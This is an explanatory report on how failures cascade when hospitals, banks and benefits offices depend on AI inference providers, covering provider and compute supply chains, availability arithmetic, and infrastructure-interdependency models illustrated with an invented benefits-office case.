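# Cascading failures when essential services depend on AI inference

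## What AI inference is and what it runs on

AI inference is the process of running a trained AI model to answer a request. It happens every time somebody uses the model, after training has built it. Organisations that rely on a large model seldom run it on their own machines. They send text over the internet to a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that offers a model's answers as a service. The provider runs the model on specialised chips, often in data centres owned by other companies. Hospitals, banks and government offices now send such requests in their ordinary work, so a fault in a distant data centre can halt a task in an office that has never dealt with the data centre's owner.

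*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents these dealings as a network, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify links between about 9,700 organisations, but the network is incomplete because companies keep many of their deals private. A firm can also hold several positions in the network, as a cloud company does when it trains its own models, but any single request follows a definite path.

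### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a long case file and clicks a button for a summary. The office's software combines the text of the file with written instructions (the prompt), adds a key that identifies the office as a customer, and sends everything to an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another company's service. The request can fail on the office's side if the connection drops, the key expires, or the software stops waiting too soon. A developer can also change the prompt for the worse, which degrades the summaries even when the rest of the chain works. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, a programming tool, made its results worse for many users while the underlying API worked normally, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

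There is often an intermediary between the office and the model provider. It may be a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which both offer Anthropic's Claude models. Or it may be a gateway, software such as LiteLLM or OpenRouter that gives the office one interface to many providers, caps how many requests the office can send, and moves traffic elsewhere when a provider goes down, which engineers call failover. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the modern gateway as an active control plane, meaning software that configures and directs a computing service, as distinct from the part that processes requests.

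Gateways have faults of their own, and errors at the model provider can trigger some of them just when an office needs its gateway to work. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a gateway that counted requests in progress to enforce a limit. A bug stopped it from subtracting requests that ended in an error at the provider, so the count rose until the gateway locked the customer out permanently. The catalogue has only five entries, three of them from one project's public bug reports, so it can't be used to estimate how often gateways fail.

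The model provider's API then receives the request, and a load balancer sends it to a group of machines with spare capacity. There an inference engine, the program that holds the model in memory, produces the answer a fragment at a time. The provider's control plane determines where traffic goes and which version of a model each machine runs. The service can stop even if no chip breaks. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) records that on 14 December 2025 a mistake in network routing settings cut several Claude models off from their traffic for 78 minutes.

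*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a rare inside account of this layer by Microsoft engineers, sorts 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 by cause. The inference engine accounted for about 60%, mostly requests that timed out or machines that ran out of memory and other resources. Infrastructure faults made up 20%, misconfigured models 16% and operational errors 4%. About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint (one address at which a model answers requests), which suggests that Microsoft usually contains its failures. But the sample includes only incidents graded 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the worst, so it offers little evidence about the rare outages that take down many services together.

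The provider depends on a compute supplier, which owns or operates the data centres and chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A data centre can lose power, flood, burn or be attacked. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that one can take over from another, but this helps little if an attack disables several. One Emirati insurance platform responded by trying to move its work abroad, but found that it needed regulators' approval because local rules keep insurance data in the country. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* argues from such cases that governments should plan for moving data in an emergency.

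The bottom layer consists of the chips, the network that joins them, and their power and cooling. A large model does not fit on one chip. Anthropic spreads each of its models over tens of chips or more, which must exchange data to produce each fragment of an answer, so one failed component can stop the whole group. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) cites an average uptime of 99.5% for each node, a server holding several chips, which amounts to about seven minutes of downtime a day. It also says that in today's systems the failure of a single process can force a full restart. Providers therefore run many copies of a model and shift requests among them when other copies have room.

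Nobody along this path sees all of it. The caseworker, for example, sees only a spinning icon. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that model providers, application developers and users each control some of the components, often without being able to see the others.

### Why inference differs from ordinary cloud software

When a server that hosts an ordinary website fails, the operator starts the same program on another server, and visitors notice nothing. With AI inference, it is harder to find another server, start the program on it, and keep users from noticing the failure.

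First, another server must be available. Headroom, the spare capacity immediately available for displaced demand, is limited because chips are scarce and idle ones are expensive. In the Microsoft study, spare chip capacity was "the limiting factor" in moving work away from faulty machines. Engineers resolved only seven of the 156 incidents by rerouting traffic and 15 by adding capacity, which they still did by hand. The platform's output also grew by about 27% between April and June, which reduces any reserve. Building more capacity is slow and expensive. Jabbour quotes an estimate of $9.3 million to $15 million for each megawatt of data-centre capacity in the United States.

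If the benefits office's usual provider is down and the office switches to another company's model, the replacement will behave differently. Anthropic says that "each model behaves slightly differently" and that its engineers tune their product before every release. In one case, adding a line to the prompt telling the model to keep its answers short lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3%, and several weeks of internal testing had missed the problem. That happened within one company's family of models. An office that switches between companies has at least as much to recheck, such as whether the summary still lists every change of income and is still in the form that the next program requires. The office has to build and test its substitutability, the ease with which a service can continue with another provider, another method or staff, before an outage.

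Finally, a website that is up generally shows the right page. An inference service can be up, fast and wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

A cascading failure is a failure in one system that causes failure in another that depends on it, as when drones damage a data centre and disrupt an insurance platform that runs there. Engineers often use the term more narrowly. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, uses it only for failures that grow through positive feedback.

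In a common-cause failure, a shared cause takes down several systems, rather than one system's failure triggering the next. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, in which at least two parts of an installation fail "due to a single event or cause", and gives the example of a collapsed bridge that cuts the road, the gas main and the telephone line at once. Two competing AI model providers could fail this way if they rented space in the same data centre and its power failed. An office that paid for both as insurance would be protected against either company's mistakes but not against the power cut.

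An overload cascade spreads because displaced demand exceeds the capacity of the systems still working. In an example from Google's chapter, one group of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until a second group fails and its traffic moves over, raising the load to 1,200. Servers in the first group run out of memory, miss deadlines and crash, and the number of requests the group answers falls well below 1,000 a second. Returning demand to its normal level does not restore service. If a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second has collapsed until only a tenth of its servers work, the load may have to drop to about 1,000 before the others can restart and stay up.

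Retries make the failure worse, because software that gets an error usually tries again, which adds to the requests already arriving. Pandey and Singh observed this in 100 AI agents that all met the same momentary error at a provider. The agents all retried at the same fixed interval and hit the provider's limit together each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault had passed. The standard fix is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that the retries spread out.

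Silent degradation occurs when a service keeps responding but its answers get worse. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different job. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Users whose requests were misrouted tended to stay with the wrong servers. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and one of them inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's tests did not catch the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouting was less common on Amazon Bedrock, where it never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

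Gateways can degrade silently too. In one bug that Pandey and Singh reproduced, two processes handled the same conversation at once, and the second overwrote what the first had saved. Every request still came back marked as a success. At the benefits office, a summary could then leave out a correction the caseworker typed a minute earlier. In an outright outage, such as those AI services had on 3 September 2026, staff at least know something is wrong.

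### What a percentage of availability means

Operators report reliability as availability, the share of time or requests for which a service works. Availability percentages that look similar can represent very different amounts of failure.

| Availability | Downtime in a year | In a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 1.8 days | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
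| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |

Each layer that a request passes through lowers overall availability. If the gateway, the provider's API and the data centre are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the request gets through about 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 26 hours of downtime a year. Adding a backup provider raises availability, since two independent providers at 99% each would both be down for only about 53 minutes a year. That figure assumes instant failover, enough capacity at the second provider, a model there that can do the job and no shared cause of failure. If both providers depend on one data centre with 99.5% availability, the pair can't exceed 99.5%, which means at least 44 hours of downtime a year.

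The figure also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. A service at 99.9% may fail for about a minute and a half every day or for one entire working day each year, and the full-day failure delays claimants' decisions far more. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the output either. Microsoft's engineers count the share of valid requests that succeed, and a measure of that kind counts a fluent but wrong summary as a success.

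### When a service becomes critical

"Critical infrastructure" means things a society cannot do without, but it is also a legal label. In American law it covers systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The British definition, on the National Protective Security Authority's *Contact Us* page, covers infrastructure whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services or significantly affect national security or the functioning of the state. Britain already counts data centres as a critical infrastructure sector. Such labels bring attention, advice and sometimes duties.

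The label "critical infrastructure" can be applied too broadly or too narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the US government's database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos. It also notes that attacks on systems outside the legal definition can still endanger a whole network. The problem is partly that the American definition starts from assets, such as a dam or a substation, while much of the later policy starts from functions and is concerned with whether water or electricity keeps flowing if some assets fail. The second approach suits inference better, because the payment of benefits can depend on the chain as a whole even if no single data centre is vital.

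An AI service can become critical before the law designates it as such. If the benefits office has redeployed the staff who used to read case files, the service that summarizes those files is critical to its claimants. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the AI sector already behaves like critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Lobbyists were still pressing for designation as critical infrastructure in November, according to Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026).

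How well could the benefits office, or any other public body that uses a model in its daily work, carry on if part of the chain stopped, or kept running but malfunctioned? And what backup, if any, is it required to have, such as a second provider, reserved capacity or staff who can do the job by hand?

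## Models of how failures spread between infrastructures

Engineers and economists modelled how failures spread between infrastructures well before offices relied on AI. They built their models for power grids, telephone networks and national economies, so each needs some adjustment to describe AI inference. An invented case helps show what has to change. In it, a benefits office buys inference from two model providers, A and B, which both run part of their service at the same compute site, a data centre full of rented chips. All the numbers in this case are illustrative.

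### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds. Their scheme has no equations, but it can be used as a checklist for finding such links.

Physical dependence exists when one infrastructure needs the material output of another, as a coal-fired power plant needs the coal that a railway delivers. AI inference depends on electricity in this way, and data centres can now disturb the grid in turn. In July 2024 a fault on one high-voltage line in the eastern North American grid caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power at the same time, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026). Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand,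 so losing that much demand at once is a further disturbance.

An infrastructure has a cyber dependence when it relies on information it receives through computers and networks. Rinaldi and colleagues were thinking of the control systems of power grids and railways. The benefits office depends on provider A in the same way, except that the information it receives is text. A model that records only whether the text arrived will miss silent degradation.

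Geographic dependence exists when infrastructures are so close together that one local event can damage several of them, as a fire at the compute site would damage both A and B. Internet exchanges, the places where networks hand traffic to one another, often share buildings. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) found in *SPARC* that 255 of the 552 European buildings that host an exchange host more than one. Two exchanges that look independent to a network engineer can therefore share a building and a set of generators.

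Logical dependence covers every other mechanism, and most of these are human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, puts more holidaymakers on the motorways. When provider A fails and its customers switch to provider B, any trouble this causes at B comes from the customers' choices, since no cable or contract joins A to B. Rules can also create logical dependence, as when the Emirati insurer needed regulators' approval to move its data abroad.

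Analysts have studied logical links the least. Petit and Lewis (2016), of Argonne National Laboratory, write in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that assessments rarely include them and that the category has become a "catch-all" for human factors. They recommend that analysts collect budgets, staffing plans, training records and continuity plans alongside engineering data. When overload spreads from one AI provider to a competitor, it does so through a logical link, which an analyst who maps only cables and power lines would miss.

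The scheme suits a small and partly hidden supply chain because it requires only a list of links, and a partial list is still useful. But it gives no way to compare a link whose failure could stop the benefits office with one whose failure would only slow it down.

### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, put numbers on the links. They started from the input-output model that won the economist Wassily Leontief a Nobel Prize. Leontief's equation, x = Ax + c, states that an economy's output (x) equals what industries use up in making other things (Ax) plus what final customers consume (c). Haimes and Jiang kept the form of the equation and replaced output with inoperability, the share of its normal function that a system has lost. Inoperability is 0 when everything works and 1 when nothing does. The equation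 becomes:

q = A∗q + c∗

Here q lists the inoperability of every system, c∗ lists the direct damage to each one, and A∗ is a table of weights. A weight of 0.6 means that when a supplier fails completely, its customer loses 60% of its function.

Suppose a fire destroys the compute site, so its inoperability is 1. Provider A depends on the site with a weight of 0.6 and provider B with a weight of 0.3, so A loses 0.6 of its function and B loses 0.3. The benefits office depends on A with a weight of 0.5 and on B with a weight of 0.2, and the rest of its work depends on neither. The office therefore loses 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.36, of its function.

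Suppose A uses its own model, with a weight of 0.1, to run its systems, perhaps to diagnose faults and write fixes. The first loss of 0.6 makes A worse at running itself, which adds 0.06 to its loss. That adds a further 0.006, and so on. The total approaches 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.67, and the office's loss rises with it.

| System | Weights | Loss | Loss if A also relies on its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
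| Compute site | destroyed directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Provider A | 0.6 on the site | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Provider B | 0.3 on the site | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Benefits office | 0.5 on A, 0.2 on B | 0.36 | 0.39 |

With a larger loop, the formula can give impossible results. If A relied on its own model with a weight of 0.5, its calculated loss would be 1.2, more than all of its function. Haimes and Jiang present the linear equation as a first approximation to a more general model, and it can also be inaccurate for AI inference in ordinary cases. If half of the compute site failed instead of all of it, the equation would halve every loss in the table. A real provider with spare capacity might lose nothing, and one already running at its limit might lose far more than half.

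The weights are also fixed, so the office can't reduce its loss by moving work from A to B. Research on ordinary supply chains suggests that the ability to switch suppliers matters a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites work by Barrot and Sauvagnat on natural disasters that struck suppliers, which found that customers' losses were large and fell mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace. The weight on an AI provider should therefore depend on how easily the office can replace it.

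#### Where the weights come from

Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, took the weights from US Bureau of Economic Analysis tables of what each industry buys from the others. To do so, he assumed that the economy consumes everything it produces and that an industry's purchases change in proportion to its output. Analysts can then multiply each sector's inoperability by its planned output to get its loss in money, as *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) explains.

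Models with weights taken from purchase tables spread losses from customers to suppliers. If car factories close, steelmakers sell less steel. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) applied several input-output methods to real blackouts and found that the inoperability model captured only this upstream effect. Applied to the burnt compute site, that model would count the electricity company's lost sales but not the summaries the benefits office stops receiving. The worked case avoids this problem because its weights describe how much each system needs another to function. Spending is a poor guide to these weights, because an office might spend 0.1% of its budget on inference and still be unable to process half its claims without it.

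Economists have other objections. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, argues that the model covers only part of a disaster's indirect damage, tends to overstate that part, and leaves out most of the indirect gains, so it is a bad basis for deciding which industries to help first. For example, B in the invented case might gain some of A's customers, which the equation cannot represent. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model*, are less critical and regard the model as a straightforward and potentially very relevant use of standard input-output analysis, but they also propose two alternatives.

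The choice of method can matter more than the data. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* tried different ways of feeding data into each model of the blackout after Hurricane Ian in 2022. The standard deviation of the results was about $49 million for the inoperability model and almost $5.6 billion for a model that ties lost output directly to missing inputs. The inoperability model was measuring a smaller effect, so its narrower spread doesn't show that it is right. The study concludes that the dollar figures are less reliable than what the models show about links between sectors.

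Research on solar storms offers a better template for AI. *C-SWIM* (2026), which estimates economic losses from satellite damage, starts with a table of the fraction of each sector's productivity that depends on each satellite service. It multiplies each fraction by the share of the service lost, then calculates how the losses spread from suppliers to customers. If 5% of public administration's productivity depended on AI inference and half of all inference stopped, the sector would directly lose 2.5% of its daily output for as long as the outage lasted. The AI supply chain is small, so such a table would be short, but many of its entries would have to come from private contracts and tests in which offices switch the service off.

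### Coupled networks

In the invented case, damage spreads down from the compute site to the office, and it spreads back up only because A relies on itself. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) studies networks that depend on each other throughout, using the example of a power network whose stations need computers to control them and a communication network whose computers need electricity from those stations.

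Each station connects at random to an average of k other stations, and each computer to an average of k other computers. Each station also depends on one computer, which depends on that station in turn. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to its network's giant component, the one large connected cluster that remains after parts of the network fail.

If k is 4 and an accident destroys 40% of the stations, some of the surviving stations are cut off from the main cluster, which leaves 53% working. The computers that depended on failed stations stop, and their loss cuts off other computers, which leaves 43% of the computers working. The stations that relied on the failed computers then fail, and failures continue to spread back and forth between the two networks. The paper's equations give the share still working at each stage: 60, 53, 43, 39, 36, 34, 33,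 31, 30, 28, 27, 25, 22, 18, 11 and 0%. For several stages in the middle, the losses are only one or two percentage points each, so an operator could easily believe that the worst was over.

If the accident had destroyed 35% of the stations, the same process would have settled with 46% of both networks working.

| Destroyed at the start | Left working in a single network | Left working in two coupled networks |
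|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single random network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, and it keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive, where k is the average number of links per node. With k = 4, that is 25%. Two coupled networks need about 2.46/k, or 61%. Just above that threshold about 31% of the nodes still work, and just below it none do. Surviving a small failure is therefore poor evidence that a coupled system would survive a slightly larger one.

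Most dependence in AI inference runs one way, which makes this collapse less likely. The office depends on provider A, and A depends on the compute site, but the site can run without the office. If the computers in the example depended on the stations but the stations didn't depend on the computers, the cascade would stop at its second stage, with 53% of the stations and 43% of the computers working. Dependence is mutual between data centres and the grid, and wherever a company uses its own models to run its systems. Mutual dependence would become more common if grid operators or cloud companies came to rely on AI inference to restore service.

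The mathematics also describes very large networks. Near the threshold, chance determines whether a finite network collapses, and the width of this uncertain range is proportional to one over the square root of the number of nodes. The range is about 30 times as wide for a network of ten providers as for one of 10,000, so the smaller network hardly has a threshold.

Random links are also a poor match for the AI supply chain, where Cen and colleagues found that the best-connected 10% of companies hold about 80% of the ties. Their map includes 740 companies in chips and computing, but the ties there are as concentrated as if 18 companies shared them equally. Buldyrev and colleagues did examine networks with hubs, nodes that have far more links than the rest. Hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures, because these usually hit minor nodes. But hubs make coupled networks more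 vulnerable, since a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A large model provider would have this weakness if it relied on a small supplier to check its customers' keys. However, this result assumes that nodes are paired at random, whereas big companies can choose their suppliers.

#### A coupled model on a real map

Shreedhar and colleagues replaced the random networks with a map of Europe's grid, containing 20,085 high-voltage substations and the exchange buildings that they probably feed. Disabling the 5% most central substations cut power directly to only 0.1% of exchange sites. The damage also split the grid into disconnected islands that must each balance their own supply and demand, and the loss then rose to between 9% and 52%. The range is wide because nobody can know in advance which islands would keep their power. The low figure comes from a rule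 matched to a European grid split in 2006, and the high one from a rule matched to the Italian blackout of 2003 and the Iberian one of 2025.

The length of a blackout also matters on the real map, whereas the original model does not include time. The industry standard requires a data centre to store 12 hours of fuel, so without refuelling, exchanges go offline only in blackouts longer than that. The study also tested failover on the live internet by withdrawing the routes to its own test sites and tracking where the traffic went. Most of it moved to nearby sites, which often shared a grid with the failed one. In a simulated cascade that disabled four metropolitan areas, between 7% and 40% of the monitored addresses in each area moved to another of the four before reaching a working site. A model provider with a nearby backup site could have the same problem.

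*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that models based only on a network's layout can mislead, because failures also spread through the way people operate the equipment. Its model includes a state of reduced operation between working and failed. Models of AI inference need such a state, since providers can slow the service, limit how much customers use it or offer a smaller AI model without stopping.

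### Overload

*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models overload cascades. In the model, one unit of traffic passes between every pair of nodes by the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of routes that run through it. Each node's capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, where α sets the spare margin. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node pushed over its capacity fails too, and the traffic moves again.

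In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few hubs carried much of the traffic, removing the busiest node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others when every node had 20% spare capacity above its normal load. With 100% spare capacity, the network still lost more than 20% of its nodes. Removing a random node usually did little. In networks where every node had three links, no cascade occurred even with 5% spare capacity. On a map of the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded node cut the main connected part to less than half its size, even with 100% spare capacity.

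Kornbluth, Barach and colleagues (2018), in *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks*, started with larger losses and found an abrupt threshold between most of the network surviving and almost none of it surviving. The threshold depends on the margin.

For AI inference, a model of two providers is more useful than a network of 5,000 nodes. Suppose provider A serves 60 units of demand and provider B serves 40 but could serve 50. If A fails, B can take on 10 more units, so it avoids overload only if at most one sixth of A's demand moves to it. If half moves, demand on B rises to 70 units, 20 more than it can serve.

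The size of the failed provider matters as much as the margin. If A had the same 25% margin as B, it could serve 75 units and would survive B's failure as long as no more than 15 of B's 40 units (37.5%) moved to A. Giving every company the same percentage margin therefore protects well against the loss of a small provider but poorly against the loss of a hub.

A third provider can help or can spread the damage. Suppose that C serves 20 units of demand and can serve at most 25, and that one third of A's users leave, half of them for B and half for C. B reaches its limit of 50 and keeps running, but C reaches 30 and fails. If even one unit of C's demand then moves to B, B fails too. Repeated requests reduce the share of A's users that B can accept. If every displaced user's software sends each request twice, that share falls to one twelfth.

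A provider's own software determines what happens when demand exceeds its limit. In Motter and Lai's model an overloaded node fails completely, so at 51 units B would fail and nobody would have service. A provider that turns away the excess goes on serving 50 of the original 100 units. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, a follow-up by Motter, reports that deliberately shutting down lightly loaded nodes soon after the first failure greatly reduces the size of a cascade. These nodes add traffic to the network but carry little of it for others. Refusing low-priority requests to keep hospitals connected follows a similar logic.

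Overload models fit a hub-shaped supply chain well, and their arithmetic works with two or three providers. Their use of shortest routes doesn't carry over, because requests to one provider never pass through another in normal times. An analyst instead needs each provider's usual load, its spare capacity and the share of users who would switch, and providers treat the first two as trade secrets. Spare capacity may be small, since Microsoft's engineers named spare chips as the limiting factor when they had to move work off faulty machines. Even the providers are uncertain what share of users would switch, since it depends on how many customers have prepared a second supplier and how many ordinary users open another chatbot. Such switching may have caused a rush of users to ChatGPT during the outages of 3 September 2026.

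A public body that arranges automatic failover protects itself but adds to the load on everyone else's backup. One office can reasonably count on B's spare 10 units, but if every customer of A makes the same plan, most of the plans fail together.

### Shared causes

Reliability engineers model common-cause failures with the beta-factor method, in which beta is the fraction of a system's failures that come from causes it shares with its backup.

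If providers A and B are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and fail independently, both are down together for 53 minutes a year. If beta is 0.1, a tenth of each provider's downtime, or 8.8 hours, comes from causes that stop both at once. The remaining 0.9% of downtime overlaps by chance for another 43 minutes. Both are then down together for about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times as long as if they failed independently.

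| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two providers both down, per year | Three providers all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |

Even a 1% share nearly doubles the time that both providers are down. At 10%, a third provider prevents only about 40 minutes of downtime a year. The office would gain more from a second provider that uses a different data centre, cloud company or network supplier.

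Beta, the share of outages with a shared cause, is hard to measure. If A has 20 outages a year and a tenth have a shared cause, a year of data contains only two shared outages, too few to tell a true share of 5% from one of 15%. The times of the outages also don't show why they overlapped. A common network supplier may have failed, or A's customers may have switched to B and overloaded it. Using different suppliers helps in the first case and adding spare capacity helps in the second, so an analyst also needs the companies' accounts of what went wrong.

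Errors in AI models' answers can have a common cause even when every service is running. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulated a fleet of AI agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products share. Each agent caused a little harm of its own, and in 3% of episodes a shared fault hit all of them. Adding agents averaged out the individual harm, but even with 2,048 agents, the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes never fell below about 0.75 of the damage that the shared fault does. The average over all episodes was 0.18. The units are abstract, and the result follows from the assumption that a shared fault exists, so the simulation cannot show how often such faults occur.

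*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that insurers may buy from several software vendors without noticing that all of them use the same underlying model. If that model became unavailable, several insurers might be unable to process claims at once. The paper also notes that insurers benefit from sharing a model because one fix reaches all of them.

Buying models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In a simulated financial market, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. This result concerns wrong answers and does not show whether the two companies' services go down together. An office therefore needs separate estimates of beta for outages and mistakes, and adding a second provider may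 lower beta for outages far more than for mistakes.

### Models that include AI vendors

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a cascade model fitted to records of AI-service failures. The closest attempt, *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026), simulates an attack on one of 60 AI vendors that serve 220 banks. At each step, the attack may spread to other vendors that share a bank with the infected one, until they install a fix. Infected vendors impair their banks, and badly impaired banks pass losses to other banks through the loans between them. In 150 runs, attacks on the most critical vendors caused about 8.3 times the average loss of attacks on mid-ranked vendors, although the most critical vendors scored only about 3.1 times as high on Leytes's criticality scale.

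Leytes generated synthetic vendors, banks and links between them from chosen statistical distributions, and warns that "no numerical result in this paper should be read as a forecast". It is plausible that losses grow faster than a vendor's importance in any concentrated network, but the simulation can't confirm this for the real one. The mechanism also fits outages poorly, because malicious code might pass between two vendors through a shared customer, but a power cut will not. The simulation treats an outage, a corrupted AI model and a data theft as the same kind of event at the vendor, although they call for different defences.

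Insurers have worked on cloud computing for longer. An early model by Lloyd's of London and the risk modeller AIR Worldwide estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for at least three days would cost US businesses $15 billion (Verisk, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*). Lopez and Nkameni (2026) give a more detailed method in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*. It uses the share of each customer's business that relies on the provider, the length of the outage, the time before the customer's backup plan starts, the fraction of the loss that remains once the plan has started, and the time the customer needs to return to normal after the service is restored.

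These quantities also apply to the benefits office. Suppose A is down for six hours, the office's backup starts after two, the backup removes 70% of the loss, and clearing the backlog takes four hours. The office loses two full hours, then 30% of the next four, then a share that falls from 30% to zero during the recovery. The total loss is equivalent to 3.8 hours of complete stoppage, compared with 8 without a backup. If the outage lasts only ninety minutes, the backup never starts. The office could measure all of these numbers in a drill except the length of the outage.

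Lopez and Nkameni assume that, in the insurer's worst case, all of a provider's users lose service together. This describes a common-cause failure well, but their loss formula has no term for customers who move to another provider and overload it. This is the weakness that matters most when chips are scarce.

Commercial risk modellers regard modelling cascading AI failures as work still to be done. In April 2026 CyberCube, which sells cyber-risk models to insurers, warned that shared dependence on compute, cloud and model providers would require "explicit modeling" if AI became core operational infrastructure, according to Artemis. In September CyberCube (2026) published descriptions of six families of AI-related events and a framework for analysing losses. These help insurers sort scenarios but don't estimate how often providers fail together.

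Better data would improve these models more than better equations would. Cen and colleagues counted publicly reported ties, so a small pilot announced in a press release can count as much as a contract that a whole service depends on. The European grid study gives some idea of how much a measured map can help. In a simulated attack on ten substations, 167 exchange sites lost power. When Shreedhar and colleagues used their map to choose ten substations to reinforce, the number fell to 47, compared with 80 under the best standard method of ranking substations. A comparable map for AI would have to start with which providers run on whose computing.

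## Who runs on whose computing

Most of what the public knows about where AI models run comes from companies that were raising money. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic published its prospectus in October. US law requires companies selling shares to the public to disclose the suppliers and contracts their business depends on. Together with company announcements and outside research, the two filings give a rough picture of the providers behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These sources show who rents from whom and for how much, but seldom which building processes a given request.

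### Four providers and their suppliers

| Provider | Where its models run | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave data centres | Mainly Nvidia |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX data centres; its own leased sites to follow | Amazon, Google, Nvidia, AMD |
| Google (Gemini) | Its own data centres, plus capacity rented from SpaceX | Mainly its own |
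| SpaceXAI (Grok) | SpaceX's own sites, chiefly Colossus 2 in Tennessee | Nvidia |

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the prospectus that the company spent years building software that decides which work runs on which chips at which cloud, partly to depend less on any one supplier. That software is the best reason to think Claude could keep running after the loss of a single site. It also makes it hard to say where Claude runs, because the location changes whenever the software moves work.

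*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes a minimum of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google and Amazon will receive about 84% of the total. These sums are a poor guide to which cloud handles most requests today, because Anthropic pays over many years, as the clouds deliver the capacity.

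All three clouds also sell AI products that compete with Claude, have invested in Anthropic, and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that the clouds could "prioritize their own compute needs". In Rinaldi's scheme this would be a logical dependence, since Claude could lose capacity at Google without any machine breaking. Around 30 September 2026 Anthropic began signing leases for its own data centres, which partners will manage, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. In July it had been discussing a lease with Meta, another rival, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

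According to its announcements, OpenAI was running some early training and inference by July 2025 at a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle operates. In October it contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and in November it agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon.

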